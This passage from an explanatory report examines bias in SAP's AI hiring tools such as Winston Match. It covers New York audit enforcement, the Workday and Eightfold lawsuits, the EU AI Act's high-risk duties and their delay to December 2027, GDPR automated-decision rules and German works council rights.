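The claim that skills are neutral is weaker. The pymetrics games contained no names, schools or career histories, and the company tried to remove bias from each model, yet gaps between racial groups remained. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers do not yet know why. With CVs, some possible causes are easier to see. Winston Match draws on job titles and time spent in past jobs, but men and women often do different jobs, and illness or childcare shortens some careers. The skills may still be necessary for the work, so a gap should be investigated before anyone calls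 it discrimination.

Removing names blocks one obvious source of bias, and SmartRecruiters kept employer and university names out of both the training data and the ranking. The differences in the 2023 audit appeared despite these precautions. Deleting information about race and sex everywhere would also make bias impossible to measure, because ConductorAI needed that information to calculate its ratios.

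A recruiter's final decision is a safeguard only if the recruiter looks at people whom the software ranks low. At pymetrics the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read, and the software did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on smaller pools, in which employers shortlisted 18% to 31% of the applicants ranked in the bottom half. So recruiters do sometimes overrule a ranking, but they may do so for reasons that don't change the gap between groups. SmartRecruiters itself recommends training users not to give the scores too much weight.

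### SAP's replies on bias

Daniel Beck, chief product officer of SuccessFactors, told TechTarget (2026) at SAP's Sapphire conference, "We test everything we put in front of a customer to reduce bias." He said SAP was certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and did not want software recommending whom to hire or transfer "without a human in the loop". He accused many vendors of taking shortcuts with the data they use for recruiting, and estimated that half the major vendors faced class-action lawsuits.

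Beck gave no test results in the interview. The certificate shows that an organisation has procedures for identifying and managing the risks of its AI, which is useful, but an employer cannot tell from it how often Winston Match puts older applicants or Black applicants near the top of a list. The employer would need the impact ratios for each job to know that.

### Weak enforcement in New York and a federal retreat

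The audits that New York requires often fall short of this. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 116 of them, published between July 2023 and November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always in a breakdown that included race. The law does not require employers to act on such a result.

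In 83% of the audits, race or sex was also missing for some applicants. If all these people had belonged to whichever group was being examined, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though Gerchick and colleagues consider that assumption unlikely. Some auditors used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator. An employer may also publish an audit based mostly or entirely on pooled data from other companies, so applicants often cannot tell whether the figures describe the employer they are applying to.

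The law's narrow scope helps explain why so few audits exist. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer that believes its recruiters make the decisions can conclude that it doesn't need an audit.

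Enforcement has been poor as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the recommended changes. It can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

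The federal government is moving to withdraw the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. It argued that the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal results regardless of intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them. The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

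Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that withdrawing the guidelines would not by itself end liability for adverse impact, because that liability does not depend on them. But the commission would be less likely to pursue such cases, so enforcement would depend more on private lawsuits.

### The lawsuits against Workday and Eightfold

Two American cases, neither concerning SAP, test whether the vendor of a hiring tool can be liable, as well as the employer that uses it.

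In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued Workday, which sells HR software that competes with SuccessFactors. He says companies using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 jobs, and he alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case in 2024. As Dunham reports, Lin has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do.

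In May 2025 the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let the age claim against Workday proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty. They had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to the law firm Wiggins Childs (2026). However, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the standard of proof at this stage is low and that the court can break up the group once both sides have gathered evidence.

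Lin again ruled mostly against Workday on 22 June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants in other states because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its Californian headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out applicants based on signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment, to proceed. She dismissed a claim concerning Asian applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. The rulings determine which claims may proceed and do not decide whether the software discriminated.

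Two job seekers sued Eightfold, another seller of matching software, in January 2026. They allege that the company gathers data on applicants from social media and other online sources and sells employers rankings that applicants cannot see or correct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). They argue that its "Match Score" is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). The case has since moved from state to federal court. In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the company only supplies software for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

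If the plaintiffs win, applicants could gain a way to challenge mistakes like the one Winston Match might make by crediting Lena with digital marketing experience she doesn't have. It is less clear whether this would extend to software that scores only the CVs people submit, because the complaint relies partly on Eightfold's alleged collection of data from elsewhere.

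## What high-risk status under the EU AI Act requires of SAP and employers

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets duties that a company must meet before it sells or uses a hiring tool, whereas American courts usually consider a tool after someone says it has harmed them. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as inferring workers' emotions, and allows systems it calls high-risk only under strict conditions. The label depends on a system's purpose, so even an accurate and carefully tested hiring tool is high-risk.

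The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For SuccessFactors, SAP is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

### Which HR tools count as high-risk

Point 4 of the Act's Annex III lists the high-risk uses of AI in employment. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Point 4(b) covers systems intended for making decisions on working conditions, promotion or dismissal, assigning tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring or evaluating their work.

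Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system on this list if the system does no more than one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a written evaluation;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
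- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

A system that profiles people cannot use these exemptions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work. The rule matters in recruitment because the software's purpose is often to evaluate people.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) set out how the Commission interprets these rules. They were still a draft in late July, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Under the draft, providers should interpret the exemptions narrowly. A tool that scores or ranks people does more than a narrow procedural task, and requiring a human to review the results does not make it exempt.

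### Four SAP features under the test

The classifications below are an analysis based on the Act and the draft guidelines, not the ruling of any authority.

| Feature | Part of point 4 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Winston Match | 4(a) | High-risk |
| Skills matching | 4(a) | Probably high-risk |
| Inferred skills used for promotion | 4(b) | Probably high-risk |
| Job description writer | 4(a) | Exempt if a person sets the requirements |

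Winston Match is the clearest case of a high-risk system. It closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples, a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, rankings or labels such as "high fit", which recruiters remain free to overrule. Winston Match also profiles applicants by inferring their skills and estimating how good they are at each one.

SAP has a better argument for exempting skills matching, which produces no overall score. The draft exempts software that only organises the information in CVs for recruiters to search. But skills matching also compares applicants with the job's requirements and shows the recruiter which skills are missing. The Commission treats such comparisons as high-risk if they may limit an applicant's chances. The feature also suggests skills that an applicant could easily acquire. These suggestions are predictions about a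 person, so they look like profiling too. An exemption would be plausible if SAP reduced the feature to extracting skills.

Inferred skills fall under point 4(b) once they influence promotion decisions. In the draft, a decision can include a failure to act, and it can be one that a manager formally makes but bases heavily on software. A high-risk system could therefore affect an employee whom nobody considers for a job because the software missed one of her skills. Inferred skills would fall outside point 4(b) if only the employee saw them and used them to choose voluntary training, since the Commission excludes a similar training tool.

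Whether the job description writer is high-risk depends on whether the recruiter or the tool determines what the job requires. The draft exempts a tool that writes a description from tasks, qualifications and skills a recruiter has already defined, but not one that works out the necessary qualifications from a general outline of the job. SAP's tool could do either, depending on how much the recruiter has entered in the requisition.

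The link between the writer and skills matching makes an exemption harder to defend, because a phrase the writer adds can become a skill that applicants have to match. The Commission would assess connected components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. An employer that uses the writer without skills matching would have a simpler case for an exemption.

According to the draft, tools that only flag discriminatory wording fall outside point 4. Job Analyzer is probably one of these tools, but the tool in the Commission's example uses terms that human experts have defined and reviewed. SAP designed Job Analyzer to learn from past postings instead.

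### What SAP must do

As the provider, SAP has heavier duties than employers. For each high-risk system, it must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data for quality and possible bias, and keep technical documentation. It must build in automatic logging and design the software so that people can understand its output and overrule it. It must also assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. SAP can do this assessment itself, because the Act does not require an outside body to check HR systems.

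SAP will also have to give employers instructions that state how accurate the system is and how SAP measured this. It would then have to explain a figure like the 85% that SmartRecruiters advertised. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy and has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. It also doesn't require SAP to publish pass rates for men and women or for ethnic groups, whereas New York's audit law requires these rates to be published for the tools it covers.

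If SAP decides that a feature is exempt, it must document its reasons before selling the feature and must still register it. The public will therefore be able to look up which HR features SAP considers exempt.

The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. For Winston Match, SAP would need such an agreement with its supplier AdeptID.

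### What employers must do

Article 26 sets out the employer's duties, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* reproduces it in full. An employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior recruiter who is not allowed to depart from the ranking would not meet this standard. The employer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and stop using the system if there is reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

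An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It must also tell applicants if it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them. Lena would learn that software had assessed her application, but Article 26 does not entitle her to see her score or the digital marketing experience that the software had wrongly credited to her. If the employer rejected her on the basis of the score, she could ask under Article 86 for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

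The duty to tell applicants like Lena about the matching software comes from Article 26. People sometimes attribute it to Article 50, the Act's best-known transparency rule, which covers such things as chatbots and AI-generated images and text. Article 50 could apply to a chatbot on an employer's career site.

Only some employers that use a high-risk system must assess its impact on fundamental rights. Article 27 limits this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. A city council that used Winston Match would need the assessment. A furniture wholesaler would not, though it might still need a data protection impact assessment, which the General Data Protection Regulation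 (GDPR) requires separately.

An employer can also become a provider without intending to. Suppose SAP offered inferred skills only to help employees choose training, and a company used them to select managers. The company would have given the system a new, high-risk purpose, so it would take on the provider's duties under Article 25. Providers and deployers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

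### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both the provider's and the employer's duties to 2 December 2027 for all systems listed in Annex III. The EU's Official Journal published the regulation nine days before the original start date.

The European Union said it changed the date because the technical standards for complying with the rules and the official guidance were late, and some countries had not yet set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive.

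The delay leaves applicants without the new protections for another sixteen months. It is also broader than these reasons justify, since an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses matching software. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed concern about the delay and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

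For SAP's current products, the amended Article 111(2) may matter more than the new date. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exception covers later sales too, so a company that bought an unchanged Winston Match in 2029 could use it without taking on the Article 26 duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

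SAP updates its cloud software often, so its matching tools may soon change. But the law doesn't specify whether changes such as retraining a model on new data count as significant changes in design. A provider that wanted to avoid the rules would have a reason to release its product before the deadline and describe later changes as minor.

The amending law also makes it easier to test for bias. Providers and employers may now use data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR strictly protects, to detect and correct bias if no other data would do and they meet conditions on security, access and deletion. The law does not require employers to run these tests.

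### SAP's statements and its own high-risk category

SAP has publicly committed to complying with the Act and has signed the EU AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to prepare for it. It has also argued for looser rules. In July 2025 its chief executive, Christian Klein, and the head of Siemens called on the EU to revise its AI legislation.

In December, SAP told customers in its *EU AI Act Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it had begun classifying its AI features and would register the relevant systems once the review was complete. The FAQ did not name any HR feature. A brief that SAP (2026) published on 17 June 2026 covers Joule Agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks in SAP's software. SAP places agents that support candidate screening and ranking, performance evaluation or task allocation under point 4 of Annex III. SAP says that most of the high-risk agents it has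 confirmed so far are in SuccessFactors, and that its assessment is continuing.

SAP did not mention Winston Match or skills matching in the brief. But if an agent that ranks candidates is high-risk, SAP could hardly classify Winston Match differently, since it also ranks candidates.

SAP also uses the term "high-risk" in its internal ethics rules, but with a different meaning. In an introduction to an earlier edition of its ethics handbook, SAP classed a planned use of AI as high-risk if it met any one of several criteria, including processing personal data, making automated decisions and belonging to a sensitive sector such as HR. All four features would qualify, even a job description writer that the Act exempts. SAP's ethics organisation checks the classification, and a steering committee then reviews the case and recommends any further action.

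The current edition of the *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, 2026) keeps a similar process. It requires an impact assessment for every use of AI at the start of development, and approval for high-risk uses. This could catch problems earlier than the Act would, and in more products. But SAP is reviewing its own work, so employers cannot treat its approval as proof that a product complies with the law.

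SAP's (2026) ethics policy, which took effect on 15 June, forbids the company to develop or sell AI for discrimination. It also makes customers "solely responsible" for using SAP's systems lawfully. That fits the employer's role under the Act, but it does not relieve SAP of its own duties as a provider.

### When a score is itself a decision

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the delay to the AI Act does not affect it. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's introductory text gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Vendors of matching software usually respond that a recruiter makes the decision.

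The EU's Court of Justice weakened that defence in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise the law would leave a gap, because the agency would not count as having decided anything and the bank could not explain how the agency had calculated the score.

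Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the recruiter opens only the first 40 applications in a list sorted by Winston Match. The recruiter makes a real decision about those 40 applicants. The other 360 miss out because of their scores, without anyone opening their applications.

If recruiters routinely stop reading at the same point, the score settles the outcome for everyone below it, so Article 22 probably covers the 360 unread applicants. The employer could reply that the software rejected nobody and that the recruiter was free to read on, but in that case the reply would be weak. The SCHUFA ruling concerned credit, however, so applying it to hiring is an inference. SCHUFA also produced scores for its own business, whereas a software vendor normally handles applicants' data on the employer's behalf, so responsibility would fall mainly on the employer.

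If Article 22 of the GDPR applies, the employer needs a law that authorises the automated decision, the applicant's explicit consent, or proof that the decision is necessary for a contract. Consent is doubtful when applicants fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. Even when the employer relies on consent or a contract, applicants may ask for a person to review the decision, and may contest it. Reading a random sample of the lower-ranked applications would show whether the software was missing good candidates, but it would not help the applicants outside the sample.

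### German works councils

The AI Act lets member states give workers more protection, and the 2026 amendments kept that provision, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them, and its rights do not depend on whether a system is high-risk. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A central store of inferred skills may count as such software.

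Employers in Germany also need the works council's approval for guidelines on selecting people for hiring, transfer or dismissal, even if they use AI to draw up the guidelines. The council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess an AI system. So well before December 2027, it can demand to know how SAP's software ranks people.
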